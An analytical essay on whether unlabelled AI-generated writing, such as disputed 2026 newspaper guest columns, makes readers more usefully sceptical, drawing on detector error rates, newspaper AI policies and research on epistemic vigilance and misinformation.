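# Unlabelled AI-Generated Text, Reader Scepticism and the Case for Disclosing Machine Authorship

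## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes prose on request, after training on a large body of existing writing. Text is machine-written (many sources say "AI-generated") if all or most of its wording comes from such a model. People now publish machine-written text as news reports, book chapters, forum comments and opinion columns. A label is a visible notice that a text is machine-written. Readers of unlabelled text may not wonder whether a machine wrote it, and those who do have to judge for themselves.

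The usual objection to unlabelled machine-written text is that it misleads. Others argue that it does some good, at least when it carries opinion, because readers who catch a machine-written column learn that fluent prose doesn't prove there was thought behind it, and they read the next column more warily. Opponents reply that most such text goes unnoticed, spreads unreliable claims, and makes readers trust honest writers somewhat less whenever someone does catch it. Both sides are predicting how readers behave, so evidence can bear on the dispute.

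### What has to happen for the argument to work

The claimed benefit depends on a chain of five steps:

1. Noticing: something in the text strikes the reader as odd.
2. Attribution: the reader puts the oddness down to a machine.
3. Distrust: the reader trusts that text less as a result.
4. Spillover: the wariness carries over to other texts.
5. Discernment: the reader becomes warier of the unreliable texts in particular.

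Readers drop out along the way. Suppose half of a column's readers notice something, half of those suspect a machine, half of those trust the column less, and half of those carry the doubt elsewhere. One reader in sixteen then comes away warier of other writing, and it is still open whether the wariness lands on the right texts. (The halves are pure illustration.)

Labelling is an alternative to this chain, because everyone who reads a label can skip the noticing and attribution steps. The case for leaving labels off therefore depends on the later steps working better for readers who discover machine authorship themselves than for readers who are told, or at least well enough to make up for the readers who never discover it.

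One reader's account covers noticing, attribution, distrust and spillover, which make up most of the chain. In *A Silver Lining of Slop*, a post on a personal blog, Brennan (2026) describes seeing many dashes and familiar chatbot phrasing, realising that no human wrote the text, and feeling cheated of the time spent reading it. When this happens in forum comments, Brennan takes it as a reminder to give up on internet comments generally. But Brennan expected little from comments in the first place, so it is hard to say how far trust fell, and nothing in the post indicates that the comments Brennan now skips are the unreliable ones. Brennan also thinks wholesale machine writing is fairly easy to tell from modest use of a tool. Any reader might think so, because readers don't know about the texts that fooled them.

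Noticing bad prose is easy to confuse with attributing it to a machine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of Amazon book reviews, separates reviewers who use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing from reviewers who point to something concrete, such as an author who seems not to exist. The first group has certainly noticed bad prose, but it is less clear whether they literally believe a machine produced it. Suspicion is a reader's belief, without being told, that a machine wrote a particular text. It can be wrong, in which case the distrust falls on a human writer.

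### Which evidence bears on which step

The direct test of noticing and attribution is to show people unlabelled texts, some human-written and some machine-written, and ask who wrote each. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had participants rate posts for trustworthiness before raising authorship in a separate part, because thinking about authorship could affect the ratings. They suggest that success in such a test probably overstates how well readers tell the two apart in an ordinary feed, where nobody prompts them to think about authorship. Unprompted complaints like the ones Dibia collected avoid this problem, but they come only from readers annoyed enough to write.

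In an audit, researchers run detection software on published text to estimate how much of it a machine wrote. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) did this for the American press. Audits show how much unlabelled machine-written text there is, but not whether readers notice it, because no readers take part.

Researchers can study distrust with two designs. They can leave authorship unstated, vary who wrote the text, and compare the ratings, which measures the effect of the wording alone. Or they can keep the wording fixed and vary the stated authorship, which measures the effect of the label. Joos and colleagues urge researchers to keep the two questions separate. The unlabelled design is closer to the claim under test, but its averages mix readers who suspected a machine with readers who did not, so an average showing no effect could hide a sharp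 fall in ratings among the few who suspected one. The labelled design is closer to the position of a reader who has become certain that a machine wrote the text, though a reader who finds out alone may feel deceived in a way that one who saw an honest label does not. Labelled designs measure the disclosure penalty, which is the drop in ratings of a text or its author once readers learn of the machine's part.

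To study spillover, researchers have to measure trust in texts other than the one that raised the doubt. Field experiments, which change what people encounter in ordinary use, can do this. Surveys of general trust provide weaker evidence of spillover, because people have many other reasons to trust the press less than they did, and researchers cannot separate those reasons with a survey alone.

Evidence on discernment is the hardest to get, because researchers must know which claims are true and which are false, and must ask readers about both.

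### Scepticism and discernment

Scepticism is a lower readiness to believe what one reads, whether or not it is true. Discernment is how much more a reader believes true claims than false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) computes it as the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false items.

Take a reader who believes true claims at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40. If belief falls to 60 and 30, the reader is more sceptical, but the gap is 30 before and after, so discernment has not moved. If belief goes to 70 and 25 instead, the gap widens to 45 and the reader has become better at telling the two apart. (The two can also go together: a fall to 60 and 20 is more scepticism and better discernment, with a gap of 40.)

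A study that showed people only false claims would score both the first change and the second as a success, since belief in falsehoods drops either way. Guay and colleagues object to that design on exactly these grounds. They add that a general fall in belief can do net harm, because true news is far more common than false news and the reader meets it more often. The arithmetic is simple enough to set out. Count a reader's error on a true claim as the distance from 100, and on a false claim as the distance from 0, and then average over everything the reader sees:

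| Reader | True claims | False claims | Discernment | Average error if 9 in 10 claims are true | Average error if 9 in 10 claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 40 | 30 | 31 | 39 |
| More sceptical | 60 | 30 | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| More discerning | 70 | 25 | 45 | 29.5 | 25.5 |

If belief in true and false claims falls equally, readers become less accurate when most claims are true and more accurate when most are false. Their accuracy stays the same when the two are equally common. Better discernment improves accuracy in all these cases. A defender of unlabelled text could therefore end the argument at spillover, without the last step, only by holding that most of what readers meet is false, or that believing one falsehood does more damage than rejecting one truth. The second position is respectable, and Guay and colleagues allow researchers to weight the two errors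 differently if they commit to the weights in advance.

Where readers start also matters. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) defines scepticism bias as the error on true news minus the error on false news. The reader in the example starts at −10, leaning towards credulity, and the general fall in belief moves the same reader to +10, leaning towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay reason that excessively gullible readers need more scepticism, while readers who already doubt too much need more trust in reliable information.

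Readers who have learned to spot machine-written text recognise a style of wording, and a claim in that style may well be true. Being wary of the style improves discernment only to the extent that the style and unreliable content go together, and it doesn't protect readers from falsehoods that people write in their own words.

### Who worded the text, and who tells the reader

AI-assisted text is text that a person mainly worded, with a model's help in research, feedback or light editing. Machine-written text is mainly worded by the model, though there is no sharp line between the two. Joos and colleagues describe four stages of AI involvement in social media posts. In the first, the writer uses a model only beforehand, for brainstorming or an outline. In the second, the model reworks the form of a human draft. In the third, it also adds a new idea, and in the fourth, it expands a topic or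 a brief instruction into a whole post. Posts from the first stage are AI-assisted, and posts from the fourth are machine-written. In between, the classification depends on how much of the person's wording survives. A draft is still AI-assisted if the model only corrected its commas, but a full rewrite of somebody's notes is machine-written even if every idea in it came from the notes.

Words and ideas can therefore have different sources. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the source of the words "prose provenance" and the source of the ideas "idea provenance". It opens with a *Wall Street Journal* column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Detection software flagged the column as entirely machine-written, while the newspaper's opinion editor defended it as Druckenmiller's own argument. Those statements could both be true. Researchers also disagree about which text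 counts as AI-generated. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) object that some work counts all model output, although models also paraphrase passages that people give them. They add that loose definitions make findings from different datasets incompatible.

Disclosure means telling readers that a machine wrote or helped to write a text, whoever tells them. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026), a guide from a user-experience consultancy, separates "proactive" disclosures, which come from the creator, from "third-party" ones, which come from a platform or another user. Its proactive example is a note under an article in which KXAN, an American broadcaster, explains that its journalists gathered the facts, AI helped convert the article into its present format, and staff edited and approved the result. Its third-party example is a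 notice that Google Docs attached to a passage, "This section resembles AI text."

The KXAN note describes how a text was produced, while the Google notice describes what a text resembles. Authors know how they produced a text, though they may keep quiet or lie about it. A platform often has only the finished text to judge from, so it can be honestly mistaken. A publisher can ask the author, but then has to decide whether to believe the answer. A watermark, such as the statistical one that the AI company Anthropic has released for its newer Claude models, is not a disclosure in this sense, because only software can read it.

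### Reading a detector's output

An AI detector is software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Pangram, a commercial detector, cuts a document into segments and scores each from 0 to 1. In the version described in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 means lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 means moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more means AI. Pangram 4 has three labels: human, AI-assisted and AI. A sample result in Pangram's *Inference API* documentation has seven AI segments, two AI-assisted segments and one human segment, with the overall verdict "Mixed". That document is 70% AI if only the AI segments count, but 90% by the definition in Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), which also counts AI-assisted passages. Neither figure is the probability that a machine wrote the piece. A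 false positive is human writing flagged as machine-written, and a missed case (a false negative) is machine writing passed as human. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes the trade-off between these errors. If the user requires a higher score before calling a text machine-written, false positives fall and missed cases tend to rise.

Published figures vary partly because studies classify detector verdicts differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the rate of missed cases depends on whether a "Mixed" verdict counts as a detection. The newspaper audit put Pangram's "Likely AI" verdicts in its mixed category, so its AI category includes only verdicts above that level.

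How likely a flag is to be right depends on how common machine writing is among the texts checked. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 human ones, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. If half the essays are machine-written, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 human ones, and a flag is right 95% of the time. Counting flags would give an estimate of 5.9% machine-written in the first case, nearly six times the true share, and exactly 50% in the second, because the missed essays and the false flags cancel out. Schnell chose the error rates for illustration, and Pangram's makers report much lower ones, but the same logic applies at any error rate above zero.

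A detector's percentage also doesn't show how the writer worked. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers, one who has a model construct an argument and accepts it without examination, and another who builds the same argument through a long, critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write up the argument and receive identical wording. A detector would have to give the two texts the same score, which could be accurate about the wording in both cases.

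## Machine-written opinion columns in 2026

In the second half of 2026, three guest columns in leading newspapers set off public arguments about whether a machine had written them. Each time, readers raised the suspicion without a label, so the cases bear on noticing and attribution, the first two steps of the chain. The *Financial Times* confirmed that a model had worked on Ricardo Hausmann's column. Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using one for his column in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the newspaper defended him. Jonathan Alpert denies using one for his essay in the *New York Times*.

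### Hausmann in the Financial Times

Hausmann, an economist at Harvard, published a column on 13 August arguing that steep US tariffs had not changed the country's current account deficit, because the deficit depends on saving and investment, which tariffs don't change. By the next day, readers were calling the column machine-written in the comments. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* quotes several of them. One reader called it "pure AI written slop". Another thought Hausmann should have just shared the prompt he gave the model. None of the quoted comments mentions a detector or a specific phrase, but Mediaite's reporter lists many dashes, many short sentences and odd wording as likely triggers.

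On Sunday 16 August the newspaper's editors explained in a note at the top of the column that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that their code of conduct prohibits AI in the writing process. They added the note after readers had questioned the column, according to Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. The readers were right that a model had worked on the text, though "pure AI" probably overstates its role. The newspaper didn't specify whether the model cut some sentences or rewrote all of them, so the published column could be AI-assisted or machine-written.

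All the comments Mediaite quotes are about authorship rather than the tariffs. This is only weak evidence that readers ignored the economic argument, because Mediaite was covering the dispute over authorship and would naturally have picked comments about it.

### Druckenmiller in the Wall Street Journal

The *Journal* published Druckenmiller's "Let the Bond Market Speak" on Monday 24 August. In it he criticised the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for intervening in the bond market to hold down yields on government debt. The two men had once worked together under the investor George Soros, so the column would have drawn attention however Druckenmiller had written it.

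Readers noticed the phrasing first. *Stanley Druckenmiller's AI use signals a bleak future for writing* (Hensher, 2026) describes a reader who was amused by lines such as "There is a quieter cost, too" and then ran the column through a detector. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that others complained of "it's not X, but Y" constructions and "Claude-isms", named after Anthropic's model Claude, and posted results from the detector Pangram. The economist Claudia Sahm posted a Pangram result that attributed the whole text to AI.

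On Tuesday Druckenmiller confirmed the suspicion in an interview for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now writes everything with AI for the same reason he uses a calculator for mathematics, and that he couldn't see why it was relevant when the message was his. But he denied that "the whole thing" was AI and said he had rejected many of the model's suggestions.

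The denial conflicts with the Pangram score less than it seems to, because someone can reject many suggestions and still end up with a page made entirely of the ones he accepted. But if he meant that he had worded some passages himself, his account does contradict the score, and the interview doesn't show which is right. Susie Banikarim objected to the calculator comparison in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* (2026), arguing that a calculator performs a discrete task but can't build a complex financial model or decide what assumptions go into it.

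### Gigot's defence

Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s editorial page, responded the same Tuesday with a statement calling AI "a fact of modern life". He cared whether a piece reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported for the *Washington Post* that the *Journal* had run the column without any notice about AI and added none after Druckenmiller's admission. A company spokeswoman said the newsroom works to different standards from the editorial page.

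Gigot gave his reasons in a column later that week, which *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length. His staff may not use AI to draft anything, because readers need to know that the section isn't outsourcing its ideas or prose to a machine. He treats outside contributors differently because they aren't professional writers and readers value them for their expertise, and he compared AI to the speechwriters many of them employ. According to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, he doubted that disclosure would mean much in practice and asked whether editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. He accepted that the episode might tempt some people to submit low-effort machine writing, and said his editors would keep trying to catch it.

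He had less patience for his critics, whom he called "media pharisees," according to an *Atlantic* article by Will Oremus quoted in NextDraft's *By and Byline*. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that newsroom staff and the *Journal*'s union had also raised concerns about the precedent.

Under Gigot's policy, readers can tell staff from guests by the byline, and they have his word that the staff write their own prose. But they cannot tell which guests used a model, unless the style reveals it. A reader who wants to discount machine writing would have to discount every guest, including those who wrote every word themselves.

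### Whether the argument got lost

Journalists mostly discussed the column's authorship rather than its subject. Banikarim wrote that how the column was produced had soon overshadowed its message, and Gigot made much the same complaint. Hensher's essay is an extreme example, since he dismisses the bond market in passing as a subject "that need not trouble us".

Financial readers, by contrast, paid more attention to the column's substance than to its style, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Albergotti writes that it circulated widely in Washington and on Wall Street before and after the confirmation. Sahm, who had posted the Pangram result, also called the use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026", saying Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his time writing up why Bessent was wrong.

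Sahm noticed the machine's part and publicised it, and she seems to have admired the column more for it. For readers like her, the chain that is supposed to make unlabelled text beneficial stops at the third step, because attribution doesn't lead to distrust. They probably trusted Druckenmiller's record in the markets all along and never took the prose as evidence. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, similarly suggests that Druckenmiller's readers care more about his financial views than about whether he chose every word. Hausmann also had relevant credentials, but Axios describes a very different reaction to him, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. The *Financial Times* also treated the use of AI as a breach of its rules, while the *Journal* didn't.

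### What newspapers ask of outside contributors

After Gigot's column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would take the same approach. None of those who replied was willing to, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. That summary ends with a notice saying that AI drafts such posts and human editors revise them. Any editors who had accepted machine-written columns would have had some reason not to reply to Benton, so the replies may slightly overstate the industry's opposition.

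Two of the biggest opinion sections already had strict rules. The *New York Times* issued its current guidance in May, after several disputes over freelancers' use of AI. In one, a writer's AI-generated book review turned out to copy heavily from a review in the *Guardian* (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*). The *Washington Post* asks guest writers for a written assurance.

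| Newspaper | Rule for outside contributors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | No AI in the writing process | Mediaite |
| *Wall Street Journal* | AI allowed and no disclosure required, if the argument is the author's own | Harrison Dupré |
| *New York Times* | No generative AI to draft, edit, improve or rephrase | Harrison Dupré |
| *Washington Post* | Writers confirm that they used no AI or editing software to create or manipulate the piece | Albergotti |
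| *Los Angeles Times* | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text | Abu-Fadel |
| *USA Today* | Basic spelling and grammar checks only | Abu-Fadel |
| *Chicago Tribune* | Human opinions that humans have "crafted and honed" | Abu-Fadel |
| *The Oregonian* | No AI-generated arguments or drafts; the editor finds a ban on polishing hard to justify | Abu-Fadel |

Newspapers set different limits on AI use. Having a model condense one's own draft, as Hausmann did, would break the rules at the *New York Times* and *USA Today* but might barely be allowed at the *Oregonian*. A reader who knows only that a newspaper "bans AI" therefore knows little about what its guest writers may do.

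Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. Megan Schrader of the *Denver Post* screens letters and columns with Grammarly's AI detector, but she told Benton she was certain the paper had unknowingly published machine-written material. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* has tried detectors on submissions and doesn't find them especially reliable. Brandon McGinley, formerly of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, said his team of two had relied on "gut" when they suspected AI, but that this might not be enough now that such writing is less obvious and more common.

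McGinley's paper no longer runs an opinion section, so he is presumably drawing on general reading rather than submissions. But if he is right, the first step of the chain is getting weaker. A reader in 2026 may recognise machine-written prose only when the contributor has been careless, and more contributors seem likely to be careful as they learn which phrases give them away.

### Alpert in the New York Times

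On 25 November the *New York Times* published an essay by Alpert, a psychotherapist, against cutting off relatives over their politics. Readers responded with screenshots in which Pangram, an AI detector, classified more than 70% of the text as AI-generated. The journalist Kelsey Piper posted one and found it "weird" that anyone could read the essay without immediately recognising it as AI-written.

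Harrison Dupré describes criticism of both Alpert's central argument and his supposed use of AI. Alpert suspects that objections to his argument drove some of the criticism about AI, since the topic was politically charged. He may be right, because alleging machine authorship is an easy way to attack a column one already dislikes. Readers who dislike a column also have more reason to check it for AI use, though that motive doesn't make the detector's result wrong.

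Alpert told Harrison Dupré that he had written the essay himself and had not used AI for it or his other pieces. He said he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. The essay also went through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors, so the text that Pangram scored includes their changes. The *Times* didn't respond to a request for comment.

Harrison Dupré ran the essay through Pangram and got the same figure as the readers. Her result confirms that the screenshots were genuine, but it isn't independent evidence about the essay, because she used the same detector on the same text. Her checks of Alpert's other work are more informative. Several of his other 2026 columns, for a range of outlets, scored above 90%, and a handful scored 100%. Pangram rated articles he published in the 2010s, before chatbots could have written them, as entirely human.

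If Pangram were simply mistaking Alpert's natural manner for a machine's, one might expect it to have made the same mistake about his older articles. Alpert's answer is that his writing has changed a good deal over the years and that many editors have helped to shape it. (There is also a technical reason for caution. Newspaper articles from 2012 are the kind of text that developers use as examples of human writing, so a detector might do unusually well on them.)

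The run of high scores is real evidence for Alpert's accusers, but it falls short of proof. A Pangram spokesperson told Albergotti that the false positive rate is 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging two given human articles would be one in 100 million. But errors about a single writer may not be independent, because whatever caused one false positive could cause another in the writer's next article.

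Alpert has no obvious way to prove his side either. He asked whether writers must now document how they work in case they later need to defend the authenticity of their writing. A writer who kept no drafts can currently do little more than deny the accusation.

### Other disputed accusations

Alpert disputes that a machine had any part in his writing, but more often the dispute is about how large a part it had. Pangram marked a 9 August *Washington Post* column by the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell as 100% machine-written. Schnell told Albergotti that the thinking was his own, and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like himself. By his account the column was AI-assisted rather than machine-written, but even that use is hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s written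 assurance.

Outside newspapers, the consequences of an accusation have depended on more than the evidence. Dhawan reports that in the past several months, the novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade lost lucrative book deals after people accused them of using AI. H.M. Wolfe, a writer of science fiction romance, faced the same accusation, accompanied by Pangram results, but firmly denied it and survived. Dhawan attributes this to Wolfe's devoted fans and general doubt about detectors. Dhawan chose these examples to show a double standard, so they aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that suspicion can harm writers whether or not it is correct.

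General doubt about detectors helps writers who passed off AI text as their own as well as those who were falsely accused. Futurism mentions a widely shared screenshot in which a detector called a passage of *Frankenstein* "100 percent AI generated". Anyone who has seen it has a reason to disbelieve the next accusation, even if that one is based on a better tool.

### Nobody prominent welcomed the warning

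Nobody prominent in these debates seems to have argued that obvious machine prose helps readers by putting them on their guard. Brennan's blog post remains the clearest statement of that idea. A few commentators came close by treating machine wording as useful information about the author.

In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy (2026) wants newspapers to disclose when a ghostwriter or a model has written a chief executive's column, partly because the notice would "detract from the strength of their argument". He thinks it should, if the executive couldn't be bothered to write the column. The investor Jason Calacanis, whom Nover quotes, thought that an author's unwillingness to write his own piece "should tell you it's not worth publishing". Both men believe readers should think less of such columns, but both want them labelled (Calacanis wanted the label in the first sentence),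 and neither saw any merit in leaving readers to work out for themselves whether the named author wrote the piece.

### From three cases to readers in general

Hausmann's and Druckenmiller's critics were right that AI had been involved, so readers do sometimes recognise it unprompted. How often they do is much harder to say, because the known cases are only the columns that somebody noticed. In late August, Semafor found guest essays that Pangram marked as AI, including one published in the *New York Times* on 2 August by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who did not respond to a request for comment. That essay and Schnell's both appeared before Hausmann's column, and Albergotti mentions no complaint from readers about either. If the detector is also right about Alpert's earlier columns of 2026, readers of several outlets had been reading his machine-written prose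 for months before anyone objected. The newspaper audit gives some idea of the scale, as it found opinion pieces 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain machine-written text.

The reports also don't count the readers who noticed, and a few posts can start a news story. LinkedIn users have clicked a "Seems like AI slop" button more than a million times, according to Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026), so suspicion is common in some places. But calculating a rate would require knowing how many posts those users read and how many of the clicks were correct.

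Most people who know about Druckenmiller's use of AI probably learned of it from a screenshot or a news story. Like readers of a labelled column, they were told about the AI use, but later and less reliably. Their reactions are therefore poor evidence about readers who discover machine authorship for themselves.

The only evidence about lasting effects on trust is a few remarks. The media historian Michael Socolow said that the *Journal*'s opinion section was "being enormously devalued". One of Hausmann's critics said that seeing a Harvard academic take a lazy shortcut was less disappointing than it used to be, which suggests that this reader's expectations had already fallen. A commenter under Kennedy's post concluded, "You can't rely on anything these days." If the commenter meant this literally, they have become more sceptical without getting better at telling reliable writing from unreliable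 writing. To learn whether such feelings last, researchers would have to follow the same readers and measure their trust in other columns before and after.

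## Arguments for and against a gain in scepticism

Brennan suggests in a blog post that bad machine prose puts readers on their guard, but does not develop the idea. A fuller argument can start from psychology, where researchers have long studied how people decide whether to believe what they are told.

### How people check what others tell them

People rely on others for most of what they know, and others sometimes gain by misleading them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans therefore have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

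Some of the mechanisms concern the source. A reliable informant has to be both competent and well-meaning, and either can change with the subject. In one example, Joan knows a lot about Japanese prints and is usually worth believing about them, but a buyer should be more careful if the print belongs to her. Judging informants this finely takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression.

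Other mechanisms concern the content. Understanding a sentence requires calling up some background beliefs, so readers tend to notice during ordinary reading when a new claim conflicts with those beliefs. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either what Lucy said or your belief that Gil is a doctor.

Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.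 If that is right, people check what matters to them, and someone idly skimming a column about the current account deficit may not check much.

Vigilance is different from distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching the others a little, and they pay more attention when somebody walks erratically. On the hopeful view, an obviously machine-written column makes readers more attentive in the same way.

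Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, now speaks of "open vigilance". *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) summarises this as people being open to sound arguments and trustworthy sources while checking whether claims are plausible and speakers credible. Mercier contrasts humans with other great apes, whose high distrust of one another limits their communication. So even the theory most favourable to a gain in scepticism implies that readers can be too sceptical.

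### The case for a gain

Until recently, writing a fluent column took a person some time and thought, so readers had reason to treat fluency as a sign of thought. Fluency is no longer good evidence of thought now that language models can produce it, but many readers probably still give credit for it out of habit. A column that is plainly machine-written shows them that polished paragraphs now take almost no effort. People have learned this kind of lesson before. Maynard (2026) argues mainly for the opposite view in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, but notes that people learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century.

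Wariness about online text in general could also weaken the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to believe a claim more after meeting it repeatedly. According to a review of the evidence by Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, the effect disappears when people distrust the source or think they are in a low-quality information environment. A reader who has come to think poorly of the internet may therefore be harder to persuade by repetition. (This presumably applies to repeated truths as well.)

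Readers who can no longer judge a text by its prose can look at who published it. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites as a precedent the journal that Henry Oldenburg edited at the Royal Society in the seventeenth century. Writing was easy to produce by then, but Oldenburg was selective, so readers who trusted his judgement could trust what he printed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicted a similar change for images in an essay that The Keyword dates to 31 December 2025. TechSpot quotes him as expecting people to move to "starting with skepticism" and to pay attention to who is sharing something and why, a change he thought would be uncomfortable. Price (2025) reads a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as evidence that AI misinformation makes trusted news more valuable.

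Perhaps the best part of the case is scepticism's effect on writers. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners are watching for lies. If so, a warier public would get more careful columns, which would benefit even readers who never notice anything. This would partly answer the worry that most readers drop out of the chain before the end, since a vigilant minority could discipline writers for everyone.

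That only works if writers face consequences when readers catch them. Simon and Altay think most news sources would, and describe using AI to mislead and being exposed by competitors as a "death sentence". Druckenmiller's experience suggests that the consequences can be minor for an author who has used a model without misleading anyone about the facts.

### What Simon, Altay and Mercier argued, and what they have said since

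Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave an early version of the relaxed view in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They concluded that all three fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held far more of it than most people wanted, and a small, very active group consumed most of it. On quality, they pointed out that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Because misleading content is so much rarer than reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to give misinformation the advantage. On tailoring, they argued that reaching people costs more than producing text for them,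 and that generative AI does little to reduce the cost of reaching them.

None of this means readers gain anything from machine-written text. The essay supports the argument for a gain mainly by suggesting that the losses are small, so a gain would have less to outweigh. The essay also warns that excessive alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news, and defenders of unlabelled text have to worry about the same side effect.

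Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the case in which a well-intentioned person unknowingly publishes a model's plausible mistakes, which is the case most like an unlabelled opinion column. They saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and seriously harm society. They expected publishers to control the risk in news, but added that publishers might fail.

Mercier hadn't changed his mind by 2024, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him and summarised his view: misinformation is barely a problem and is unlikely to become one soon. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in July 2025, after a year of elections that AI had not upended, and this time discussed scepticism directly. *Don't Panic (Yet)* accepts that people may grow more doubtful of new information online, but suggests that readers "may become more selective about whom they trust" and turn more to sources they consider authoritative.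 This is close to the gain that defenders of unlabelled text hope for, though Simon and Altay offer it only as a possibility. They knew of no proper evidence yet that scepticism had risen, only anecdotes and a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) lowered the credibility of media in general.

Their reassurance depends heavily on how trusted outlets behave. In 2025, they observed that mainstream news organisations in Western democracies had shown restraint with AI, and asked why machine-written content from untrusted sources would confuse anyone as long as trusted sources didn't misuse the technology. A year later, machine-written prose was appearing in the trusted sources. Albergotti reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest submissions to the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post* as at least 80% AI over about a month. That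 is only 3%, and the columns may all have been accurate, but readers who turned to the *Journal* to avoid machine-written prose could have found Druckenmiller's column there.

### Readers learn only from what they notice

A reader who thinks a person wrote a machine-written column doesn't learn from it that fluent prose can be produced with little effort. Many readers seem to make this mistake, since Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that their 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written from human-written news.

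Research on lying gives some reason to expect that readers will struggle to spot unlabelled AI text. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained people struggle to detect lies from behaviour, and suggest that liars suppress most of the signs. Careful authors can likewise remove a model's stock phrases.

If readers catch only the careless authors, they may learn little more than a list of giveaways. Someone who has learned that dashes are a sign of machine writing may then trust a carefully edited machine-written column more than before, because it has none.

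Readers can find a claim implausible without knowing who wrote it, as a defender could point out, and this does protect them. But those readers were already checking for plausibility, so they didn't learn to do so from the machine-written column.

### Fluent text may not set off any alarm

Maynard doubts whether machine-written text provokes distrust. He starts from the same theory as the optimists, that people watch for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. This is sensible, because checking everything thoroughly would take too long, but it leaves people exposed to a source that gives none of the usual warning signs.

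Maynard's "Cognitive Trojan Horse" hypothesis is that conversational AI is such a source. It is fluent, helpful and apparently free of self-interest. He calls these qualities "honest non-signals", and doesn't regard them as deceptive because they are real. But a fluent human expert has usually had to learn the subject, while a model produces equally fluent text whether or not the content is accurate.

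One objection is that people already cope well with other claims that are easy to make. Anybody can advertise a product as the best, and few customers take it seriously. Maynard answers that customers know such claims are easy to make and can see that the advertiser wants their money. With machine-written prose, Maynard argues, readers can't see how little effort it took, because a person could have spent a week on the same paragraph.

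He also cites experiments in which participants found easily processed statements truer even when they already knew the correct answer, and others in which explicit warnings didn't remove the effect. If these findings carry over to columns, they weaken the argument for a gain, because a reader could learn that fluent prose is easy to produce and still be swayed by it.

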